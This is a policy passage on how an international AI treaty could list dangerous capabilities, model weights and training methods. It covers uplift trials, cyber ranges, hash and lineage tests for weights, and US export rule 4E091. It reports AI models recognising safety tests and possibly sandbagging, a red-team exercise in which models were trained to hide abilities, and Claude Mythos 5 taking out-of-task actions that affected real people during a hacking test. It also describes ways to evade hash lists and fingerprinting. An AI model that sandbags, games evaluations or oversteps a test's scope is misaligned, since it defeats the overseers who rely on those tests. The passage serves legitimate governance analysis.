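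Anthropic's more recent tests leave even more room for interpretation. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work on biological and chemical problems with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the previous model, Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in the time allowed without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The comparisons with working without the model are also guesses by graders and participants, and such guesses can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

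Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its second biology threshold, the one for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees but calls such assessments "a function of vibes" and wants to know what score would have changed the answer. *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* notes that the company acknowledges growing uncertainty in measuring these thresholds, particularly in biology. Written argument has carried more weight since version 3.0 of its policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic recommends that every developer at certain thresholds make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, but does not unconditionally commit to doing so itself.

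OpenAI's hacking threshold has had the largest practical effect so far. The company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. "High" models could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and "Critical" models could open new ones. OpenAI will not release a High model without sufficient safeguards, and a Critical model also needs them during development. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) defines a model as Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

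On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for its upcoming model Astra, based on a few days of tests and expert opinion. It restricted the model's access to tools and networks and paused work that did not meet the new security rules. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. What counts as "many" or "well-protected" is still a matter of opinion, but OpenAI acted before it was certain. A treaty could likewise place a model that might meet the threshold under reporting duties until tests show that it falls below it.

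### An uplift trial and a hacking test

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran one of the largest published uplift trials, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Together, the tasks resemble the steps of building a virus.

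Four of the 77 people with AI completed the whole sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. At growing cells, for example, 69% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4, with a likely range of 0.7 to 2.6.

Under the specimen entry, these models would have stayed off the list, but the trial could not rule out a doubling. So few people finished that roughly 14 of the 77 with AI would have had to succeed for a standard test to show a clear difference. AI models were already doing very well on written biology questions at the time, so a treaty that relied on such questions would have overestimated how much the models helped in a laboratory. The results appeared in February 2026, about half a year after the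 trial ended, and by then developers had released stronger models. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much Mythos 5.2 would help the same people.

Hacking tests are faster because they need no human participants. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, uses simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert more than ten hours. *How good is Mythos?*, a 2026 analysis of public test results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 did so in two. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 in its best attempt.

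The institute cautioned that success on its ranges shows only that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. The ranges have no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. This falls well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold. A model that fails these easy tests probably can't break into well-protected networks, but passing them doesn't show whether it can.

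### A capability that physics can settle

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which 35 countries now follow, has limited missile exports by capability since 1987. Its strictest controls apply to rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, and members normally refuse to export them. The founders chose 500 kg as the weight of a fairly crude nuclear warhead and 300 km as a distance that matters militarily even in a small region.

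Officials do not need to watch the missile fly. The regime's annex defines range as the greatest distance the design allows with full tanks, on the best trajectory, in a standard atmosphere without wind. It disregards any restriction the operator has imposed, and officials must allow for the trade-off between payload and range. For a simple rocket, a rough calculation is:

speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass) − losses

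range ≈ speed² / *g*

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose an invented missile has 1,200 kg of structure, 3,500 kg of fuel and an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres per second, and loses 600 metres per second to gravity and air resistance. It flies about 258 km with a 1,000 kg warhead, so its maker could advertise it as below the limit, but the limit covers it because it flies about 396 km with a 500 kg warhead.

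The United States and China had this argument in the early 1990s, after Washington imposed sanctions over transfers of M-11 missile technology to Pakistan. The M-11 was usually described as carrying about 800 kg just under 300 km. In October 1994 China accepted that whether the limit covers a missile depends on its "inherent capability", meaning how far it could fly with a lighter load.

The same principle would suit a treaty on AI, but there is no equation for calculating a model's most dangerous capability from its weights. Testers have to search for the best instructions, tools and budget by trial and error, and they cannot prove that they have found them. Commercial pressure can weaken even a limit based on physics. In 2020 the United States decided to treat slower drones above the limit more leniently, partly because other countries were selling them.

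### What a failed attempt proves

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has the capability, but one that fails may also have it and succeed only some of the time. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing ten in a row, but an attacker who tries 100 times has a 99% chance of at least one success. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 5%, testers need to see 59 failures in a row with no successes, and to be as confident that it is below 1%, they need 299.

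The inference budget, the amount of computation a model uses to answer, makes testing harder. Caparelli Piochi warns in *The Inference Gap* that tests at a fixed budget cannot show what a model can do when users later run it with a larger one. The paper adds that smaller models given longer to reason can beat models 14 times their size. An AI agent may call a model hundreds of times during one task, so a test of single answers can miss what the agent can do. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest budget they will offer and that testers try several budgets up to that maximum.

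This suits a company that sells access to a model on its own servers. Someone who holds the weights can ignore the declared maximum, just as a buyer can put a lighter warhead on a missile to make it fly farther. Testers could instead plot success against budget, as UK AISI does for its cyber ranges. If success is still rising at the largest budget tested, they have not found the limit of the model's ability.

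Whether a test sets its budget in tokens or dollars also matters. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed about equally well on the cyber range with the same number of tokens, but that GPT-5.5 cost a fifth to a quarter as much per token. An attacker with a fixed amount of money could therefore do much more with GPT-5.5. This is why the specimen sets its budget in dollars, although $1,000 will buy more computing every year as prices fall.

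### Testing a model that already exists

A capability entry applies only once a model exists, so unlike a compute limit, it cannot stop a project in advance. This is a weakness because a model can be dangerous before release. OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical while the model was still unreleased. The company says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their abilities. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) similarly describes risks as emerging earlier, during development.

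Tests can themselves cause harm. UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off. The model had internet access, as a real attacker would. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the task that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute tightened internet access, began monitoring runs live and reconsidered the design of its tests before resuming most of them around the start of October.

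The incident shows a conflict within the specimen entry. The third clause gives the model every available tool, because a test without them would underestimate its capabilities, but the safest test would cut the model off from the outside world. Testers can imitate the internet inside a sealed network, but this takes a lot of work, and an unrealistic imitation can make the model perform worse or reveal that it is being tested.

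Testing at intervals during training would give earlier warning. Anthropic's policy once required new tests whenever a model's effective training compute had grown fourfold. A treaty could require similar testing, but inspectors could not run a 400-person trial at each stage. They would need quick automated tests for unfinished models and could reserve the human trial for models close to the capability threshold.

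### Tests that wear out or leak

Mythos Preview did not complete UK AISI's harder range, Cooling Tower, when it was first tested. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that about a month later a newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. Once models regularly succeed on every test, evaluators can no longer use those tests to show that a model is below a higher threshold. The treaty body would have to build harder tests in advance, and tests for the Critical level of hacking would require realistic defended networks.

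Publishing the tasks would help everyone check the test, but readers of a detailed test for weapons skills would learn which steps are hard and what success looks like. Governments left the Novichoks unlisted partly for a similar reason, and publishing a full description of a biology test could do more damage than publishing a molecule's name. Developers may also train on the published questions, deliberately or because they collected them unknowingly from the web.

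SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, shows how that can distort a score. OpenAI checked 138 of the test's 500 problems and found serious faults in 59.4% of those 138, which suggests that no model could fairly score much above 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. *How good is Mythos?* takes that score as a sign that the model had memorised some answers, although Anthropic says memorisation was not the main reason for its improvement.

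The specimen therefore describes the test publicly and keeps the tasks secret. States would have to accept a listing based on tasks that most of their own experts have never seen. Letting each side's cleared specialists review the tasks and object before anyone uses them could make this tolerable, but every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

A list of tests also covers only the dangers that someone has thought of. For this reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) rejects capability tests as the main trigger for a pause. An existing entry covers every new model that reaches the pass mark, with no further vote, but adding an unforeseen danger takes an amendment. UK AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a new dangerous ability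 reached open-weight models as quickly, anyone could download a model that had it before a nine-month procedure like the chemical convention's had added the entry.

### Models that recognise a test

Recent models often notice that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI has seen the same tendency in its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

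A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during its own behavioural audits. In 43% of transcripts, it linked awareness of the test to a choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

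These figures come mainly from tests of behaviour, and they matter less for tests of ability. UK AISI explains that capability tests establish what a model can do, while alignment tests have to establish whether it will misbehave when it has the opportunity. An alignment result is worthless if the model behaved well only because it noticed the test. Capability testers openly ask for the model's best work, so the result is still valid if the model knows it is being tested and tries hard. But the model may deliberately perform below its ability, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI says it is still developing tests for sandbagging. A treaty, like any other limit that rewards low scores, would give developers a reason to train models to sandbag.

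Evaluators' most promising answer to this is to train the model on the task, which is why the specimen allows fine-tuning. In a UK AISI exercise published in December 2025, one team trained models to hide their abilities and another tried to identify those models. Reading the answers did not reliably expose the hidden abilities, but training with a single correct demonstration consistently brought them out. The training also improved some models that had not been trained to hide anything, so a jump in performance did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This hardly matters for a capability entry, because the entry depends on the higher score. However, the method requires a correct demonstration, which testers may not have for a task that no human can do.

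More realistic tests also help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in a simulated job as a research assistant at an AI company, and the models could not reliably tell the test runs from real use. Those models were older than Mythos 5.2, so the result may not hold for current ones. Uplift trials are partly protected from being recognised as tests, because a novice's questions about laboratory work look much like a student's.

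OpenAI also checks models outside the test, including by monitoring them during training and internal use. These checks could reveal an ability that a model hid from testers. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

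### Who runs the test

Companies still control much of this evidence. Under OpenAI's framework, a group of the company's own leaders recommends safeguards. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that when METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage. Anthropic removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions, but they had only Anthropic's report to work from. The reviewers expect different terms in future. Schuett and colleagues warn that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold.

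In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors have access to models, training records and staff, and that their conclusions lapse when the facts behind them change. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and consider the third and fourth technically and organisationally out of reach for now. The first matches the best current practice and still depends heavily on what the company tells the auditors. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception. A treaty between the United States and China would need something close to the fourth level, because either government could secretly help its own developers deceive the testers.

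## Listing model weights

An annex could also list the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a finished model. Since the file is stored on particular machines and has an owner, a treaty can regulate who may hold it, where, and under what security. But people can copy and change a file in minutes, so drafters have to decide which altered copies the entry still covers. They could identify weights by the model's name, by a digital fingerprint of the file, or by a property that many files share, such as being derived from the same model or the amount of compute used in training.

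### Listing a model by name

The United States briefly restricted two models by name in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the letter required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of either model. An official told Axios that access had to stay closed until the government strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks.

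Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the letter as an order to suspend access for every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the letter.

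Naming a model is quick and leaves little doubt about what the government means. But it covers only that model, even if others are just as dangerous. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and objected that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the demonstration showed. If Anthropic was right, the letter restricted one company's product and left an equivalent on the market. If a treaty listed models by name, governments would have an incentive to nominate their rivals' models.

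Names also go out of date quickly. By November Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2, which an entry for "Fable 5" would not clearly cover. A nine-month listing procedure would have added Fable 5 after its successor was on the market.

### Listing a file by its hash

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and finding two different files with the same code is practically impossible. SHA-256, a common standard, turns the text "hello" into a 64-character code that begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the "h" changes a single bit of the text but gives a code that looks completely unrelated, beginning 185f8db3.

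A hash can therefore prove that a file is unchanged, but it can't match an altered file to the original. For example, a toy model with three weights multiplies its three inputs by them and adds up the results. The table shows its output for the inputs 2, 1 and 3.

| Version | Weights | Output | Hash matches the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8137, −0.4262, 0.1519 | 1.657 | Yes |
| Rounded to two decimals | 0.81, −0.43, 0.15 | 1.640 | No |
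| Lightly fine-tuned | 0.8145, −0.4259, 0.1522 | 1.660 | No |

The outputs differ from the original by about 1% or less, but an inspector who compared hashes would see three unrelated files.

Real models behave similarly. Users routinely round weights from 16 bits to eight, which halves the file and makes the model cheaper to run. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, Kurtic, Marques and colleagues (2024) ran more than 500,000 tests on the Llama 3.1 family of open-weight models. Rounding to an 8-bit floating-point format caused practically no loss of accuracy, and rounding to 8-bit integers reduced accuracy by 1% to 3%.

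Someone can evade a list of hashes by changing the last bit of a single weight, which gives the file a new hash and leaves the model's abilities almost exactly the same. The holder of a model with 70 billion weights could make 70 billion different files this way, changing one weight at a time. Saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash. An entry that lists a hash is therefore narrower than Russia's Novichok entry for a single compound, which a chemist could evade only by making a different molecule.

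Hashes are still useful for record-keeping. If a developer registers the hash of the model it submits for a dangerous-capability test, inspectors can later check whether the file on its servers is the one they tested. This works because a developer that has followed the rules wants the hashes to match.

### Export classification 4E091

The fullest attempt to list model weights is US export classification 4E091, which comes from the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, published this rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply.

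The entry covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, the same compute threshold California later adopted. BIS chose that number because weights from smaller training runs were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models, so a lower limit would have achieved little. Companies would have needed a licence to send covered weights to any country. BIS would normally have approved applications for 18 allies and partners and refused the rest. Companies based in those countries or the United States could have stored weights in most other places without a licence if they met security conditions, but not in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

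**Open weights.** The entry did not apply to weights that their developer had published. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. US export rules also generally do not apply to published technology.

A company could train published weights further and keep the result secret without the entry covering it, as long as the extra training stayed within an allowance. The entry set this allowance at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the compute needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. But BIS's explanation of the rule, a few pages earlier, gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵. Suppose the best open model took 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, using the most efficient published methods, and a company trained it further with 2.4 × 10²⁵. A quarter of 7.8 × 10²⁵ is just under 2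 × 10²⁵, so the fixed figure applies in both versions. The total of 1.02 × 10²⁶ is over the main threshold, so the model would be exempt under the entry's wording but controlled under the explanation's.

If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished text from a single other model, the operations spent generating that text also counted toward the new model's training total. If the other model's weights were secret too, the operations spent training it were also included, which closed off some forms of distillation.

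The entry also covered weights that a foreign company had trained abroad on advanced chips subject to US export rules. The weights stayed controlled even if someone later rounded or fine-tuned them on chips outside US control. This rule avoids the weakness of hashes, but the entry gave no test for whether a file found abroad was an altered copy of a controlled one.

### What 4E091 measured

BIS explained that it would not control closed models less powerful than the best open one, since nobody has a reason to steal a model that is worse than a free one. But the text of the entry exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a threshold, however capable the model was. To set the threshold, officials would have used an average of common benchmarks to identify the best open model, then estimated how many operations the most efficient published methods needed to train a model that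 good.

Suppose the estimate came to 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Company A has secret methods and needs only 1.2 × 10²⁶ to train a model much better than any open one. Company B wastes compute and uses 2 × 10²⁶ to train a worse model. The entry would exempt A's model and control B's, the reverse of what BIS intended. The calculation used benchmarks only for the open model, and the entry did not require anyone to test the closed model's general ability or whether it could help someone make a weapon or attack a network.

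BIS acknowledged that training compute was a proxy and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. In the meantime, an exporter could classify its own model using official guidance or ask BIS for a ruling.

The entry also specified that the estimate should not fall when training methods improved. This protected exporters from having a model they had already shipped come under control again. But it also meant the effective threshold could only rise, even though developers were getting more capability from each operation every year. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train suggests that the original threshold would already have missed many of the weights BIS wanted to protect.

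### Withdrawal and replacement

The entry was never tested in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply, the Commerce Department announced plans to rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* adds that the head of BIS told enforcement officials to ignore the rule.

4E091 stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, despite the word "rescinds" in headlines like that one. BIS sent a follow-up rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it in mid-March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. BIS formally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

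The rule that removed 4E091 does not replace it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing in third countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides computing equivalent to more than about 760 H100s to companies based in China or certain other countries. None of the main changes Morrison Foerster lists is a new control on weights.

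As of early December 2026, the US export control list has no entry for model weights. The letter to Anthropic shows that the Commerce Department can still restrict a particular model, but that decision concerns one company and has no published criterion that another government could apply.

### Showing that one model descends from another

A rule that covers altered copies needs a way to recognise them. Researchers have developed several tests for this, mostly to help developers catch people who break the licence terms of open-weight models.

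*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) compares two models' weights directly. A model contains many small computing units, and their order is arbitrary because training starts from random numbers. If two developers train their models separately, unit 500 in one has no special connection with unit 500 in the other. If one developer fine-tuned the other's model, the two units will usually still resemble each other.

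The test measures how similar the units in matching positions of two models are, then shuffles one model's units and measures again. If the models are unrelated, the original order has a one in 1,000 chance of matching better than all 999 random shuffles. The researchers ran tests of this kind on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair, including those in which one or both models were fine-tuned.

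Someone trying to cheat can defeat the simple version by shuffling the units and reconnecting them, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. The researchers therefore built a second test that first matches the two models' units by comparing how they react to the same text. This test still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch. They also used it to trace parts of a model, and found how Meta had cut down its eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model to make a starting point for a three-billion-weight model.

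Both tests require the weights of both models. An inspector who can only send questions to a suspect model has weaker evidence. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether a suspect model's answers agree with those of its supposed parent more often than unrelated models' answers do. On more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the models the test flagged were descendants, and it found 80% to 90% of the descendants. At the middle of those ranges, a search among models that included 100 descendants would find 85 of them and wrongly flag about seven other models. The largest model tested had four billion weights, so the results may not hold for models hundreds of times that size.

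Training records make an outside test of a model's origin much stronger. A model predicts text from late in its training slightly better than early text, and its descendants inherit this pattern. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared how well more than 40 fine-tuned models predicted pieces of their parent's training text with the order in which the parent was trained on them. In all but six cases, the probability of so close a match arising by chance was around 1 in 100 million or less. A treaty body could run this test if every developer of a listed model deposited a record of the model's training order.

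These success rates come mainly from models whose owners were not trying to hide anything. Developers can also plant a fingerprint, for example by training a model to give a peculiar answer to a secret question. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, acted as someone who runs a stolen model and wants to hide its origin. They completely defeated ten recent fingerprinting methods while keeping the model useful to customers. Inspectors should therefore expect to need the weights to identify a stolen model that a government is hiding, and that government is unlikely to hand them over.

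Even when two models' weights are public, comparing them does not always settle whether one was built from the other. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, citing a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the two models' weights. Huawei denied it. Such a correlation means little until someone has measured how often unrelated models score as high, so a treaty would have to specify the test and its error rate before the first dispute.

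### An entry for a family of weights

With a lineage test, an entry could cover a listed model and its descendants, much as the joint Novichok proposal covered a family of molecules:

> This entry covers the weights of every model named in the treaty body's register, and any weights made from them by rounding, pruning, merging or further training, in any file format. The treaty body presumes that weights were made from a listed model's weights when its test finds a match so close that fewer than one in a million pairs of unrelated models would reach it. The holder may rebut this with records showing that the model was trained from random starting values. Holders may keep listed weights only at licensed sites and may not publish them.

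Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and comparing each of them with 50 listed ones takes 100 million comparisons. At a threshold of one false alarm per million comparisons, the test would raise about 100 false alarms if all those models were unrelated to the listed ones. Experts could examine that many by hand, so the threshold is tolerable for starting an investigation, but a penalty should require stronger evidence.

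The table compares what the different wordings would cover if the original model was closed and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

| What someone has | Entry by name | Entry by hash | Entry for a family | 4E091 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy under a new name | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A copy rounded to 8 bits | Disputed | No | Yes | Yes |
| A fine-tuned copy | Disputed | No | Yes | Yes |
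| A new model trained on its answers | No | No | Usually no | Sometimes |
| An equally able model trained separately | No | No | No | Only above the compute threshold |

The last row shows the main gap in the family entry. The entry prevents the spread of models the committee already knows about, but another developer can independently build a model with the same ability. The committee would then have to discover the new model and add it to the register.

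### Copying, publication and online access

Weights are convenient to license as long as few people hold them. BIS argued that a thief who gets only a model's design and software still needs thousands of advanced chips to train it, while one who gets the weights can skip the training. Companies can therefore concentrate their security on one file, but that file is hard to protect. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), written by Nevo and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights.

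The size of model weights makes them a little harder to steal. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight. They fit on an ordinary one-terabyte drive, and a one-gigabit connection can send them in about an hour and a half. If the data centre limited its outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, the same transfer would take almost eight days, giving guards more time to notice. The data centre could still send customers roughly 250,000 tokens of text a second. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

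A list entry for model weights is much less useful once the weights have leaked. BIS planned to refuse most applications because a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent access to a model's full abilities, and further copies would be hard to stop. Publication has the same effect on a larger scale. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that developers cannot recall open weights. Suppose 100,000 people have downloaded a model when the treaty body lists it. If 99.9% of them delete their copies, 100 people still have the model, and any of them can upload it again.

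A ban on publishing would therefore have to apply before release, so someone would have to test the model while it is still secret. Nearly every country with a capable developer would also have to join. If a company in a country outside the treaty published a model as good as the listed ones, guarding the listed models would achieve little. In that situation, 4E091 would have freed comparable closed models from control, which is sensible but is a concession that the list no longer protects that level of ability.

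Listing model weights is also politically difficult. Tech Policy Press reports that some US officials suggested export controls on Chinese open models were coming, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. A US ban could also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free speech protections either way.

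Online access raises a separate problem, because a customer can use a model's abilities without receiving its weights. BIS deliberately left such access uncontrolled under 4E091, so that people everywhere could benefit from the best models while the weights stayed in secure places. This is reasonable if the developer watches for misuse, since it can block a customer but not someone who has a copy. The letter to Anthropic instead treated access itself as something to license. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so a model with hundreds of millions of users, by the company's account, went offline.

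Neither approach restricts what a developer does with its own model. Under 4E091, an American company could have trained and run any model in the United States without a licence, because the rule covered only exports and transfers abroad. An entry that controls storage and copying has the same limit, since a company could keep its weights secure and still use the model to design a more powerful one.

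## Listing training methods

Developers can still find better ways to train AI under a compute limit or a rule on weights. An annex could address that gap by listing training methods, meaning the designs, algorithms and procedures that turn computing power into capabilities. Some entries would restrict whole areas of research, while others would restrict a single practice, such as training a model to reason in a form that people cannot read. Inspectors would find either kind harder to check than a chip or a file, because a new method may be only a page of mathematics or a few lines of code.

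### Why a compute limit might need a second list

The fullest case for listing training methods is in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement for MIRI. They call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea, but they think their ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would fail without such restrictions. AI improves through better methods as well as more compute, so a treaty that froze only compute would let AI capabilities keep rising.

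They describe three ways this could happen. The first is steady progress, which they estimate cuts the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and the draft does not require monitoring of runs below 10²². The second is a sudden jump. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of steady progress. Another such jump could come with little warning. The third is an approach other than deep learning that needs far fewer chips, though nobody can give a figure for it.

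Steady progress may also be faster than they assumed. In December 2025, MIRI published an analysis suggesting that "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an existing ability, might be 60-fold a year. If so, the drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP would take less than 14 months.

### Restricted research and approved methods

The draft has one list of research that states must restrict and another of methods that developers may use. Reworded as an annex entry, the first would read roughly as follows:

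> This entry covers research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would bring models significantly closer to superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute needed. It also covers distributed training that would let developers work outside monitored sites, methods designed to get around the compute limits, better ways of making AI chips, and faster or more efficient chip designs.

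The treaty's technical body classifies this research as "controlled" or "prohibited". States must monitor controlled research and open it to review. Nobody may carry out, fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, is unrestricted as long as it does not advance general AI capabilities.

The words "significantly" and "dramatically" would cause most of the disputes. Few inspectors would call a 20% cut in training compute dramatic, so an inspector who judged each paper separately would allow five papers that each describe such a cut. Together, the five methods would reduce training compute to 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the original, which is the whole threefold yearly gain that the draft is meant to stop.

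An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft restricts any improvement to "methods used to create frontier models" that makes models more capable or more efficient to develop or use. It defines those methods as including model designs, optimizers (the rules for adjusting weights), tokenizers, ways of choosing or generating data, ways of dividing work among chips, and training algorithms. It excludes prompting and anything else that does not change the weights. Inspectors would agree more often on how to apply this wording, but it covers almost every useful paper in the field. The draft also restricts all research into forms of AI other than machine learning.

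The later draft keeps the definition but drops the phrase from its list of restricted research. Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that the ban should extend to algorithms used in inference, but the article mentions only training methods. If someone finds a better technique for making a finished model reason at length, an inspector could read the article as either banning it or allowing it.

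The second list, the "AI Technique Whitelist", applies to training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Before a run starts, the developer submits its code and data. US and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only approved methods, and both must agree in writing. An unfamiliar method is also evidence that someone has done forbidden research.

The whitelist excludes every new method until the technical body approves it, so nobody has to predict which ones will be dangerous. Inspectors only have to compare the code with the list. The drafters still have to decide how precisely to describe each method. For example, developers routinely tune several constants in AdamW, a widely used optimizer, so a whitelist that fixed those constants would block ordinary tuning. But a whitelist that approved all "gradient-based optimizers" would have let in Muon, a newer optimizer. In 2025 the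 Chinese company Moonshot reported that Muon needed only about half as much compute as AdamW for the same result.

The whitelist also does not cover runs below 10²² FLOP, where many new methods begin. The larger model in the 2017 transformer paper took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/400 of that threshold. A single H100 at 40% of top speed could repeat the run in about 16 hours. Inspectors who checked only runs above the threshold would have missed the transformer, which Scher and colleagues use as their example of a sudden jump. They could still have kept it out of declared runs above the threshold, which matters most for methods that help only at large scale.

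### Finding forbidden research

The draft relies mainly on people to enforce its limits on smaller experiments. Each country sets up an agency that explains the limits to researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes violations. US and Chinese officials interview people who used to work on restricted topics, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The earlier version would also have tracked researchers' whereabouts. Whistleblowers and their families can get asylum, and employers cannot enforce contracts that forbid employees to report a breach. Both governments also use their own intelligence agencies.

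Some of this would be quick to set up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers calls whistleblower protection an easy first step, since it needs no technical research.

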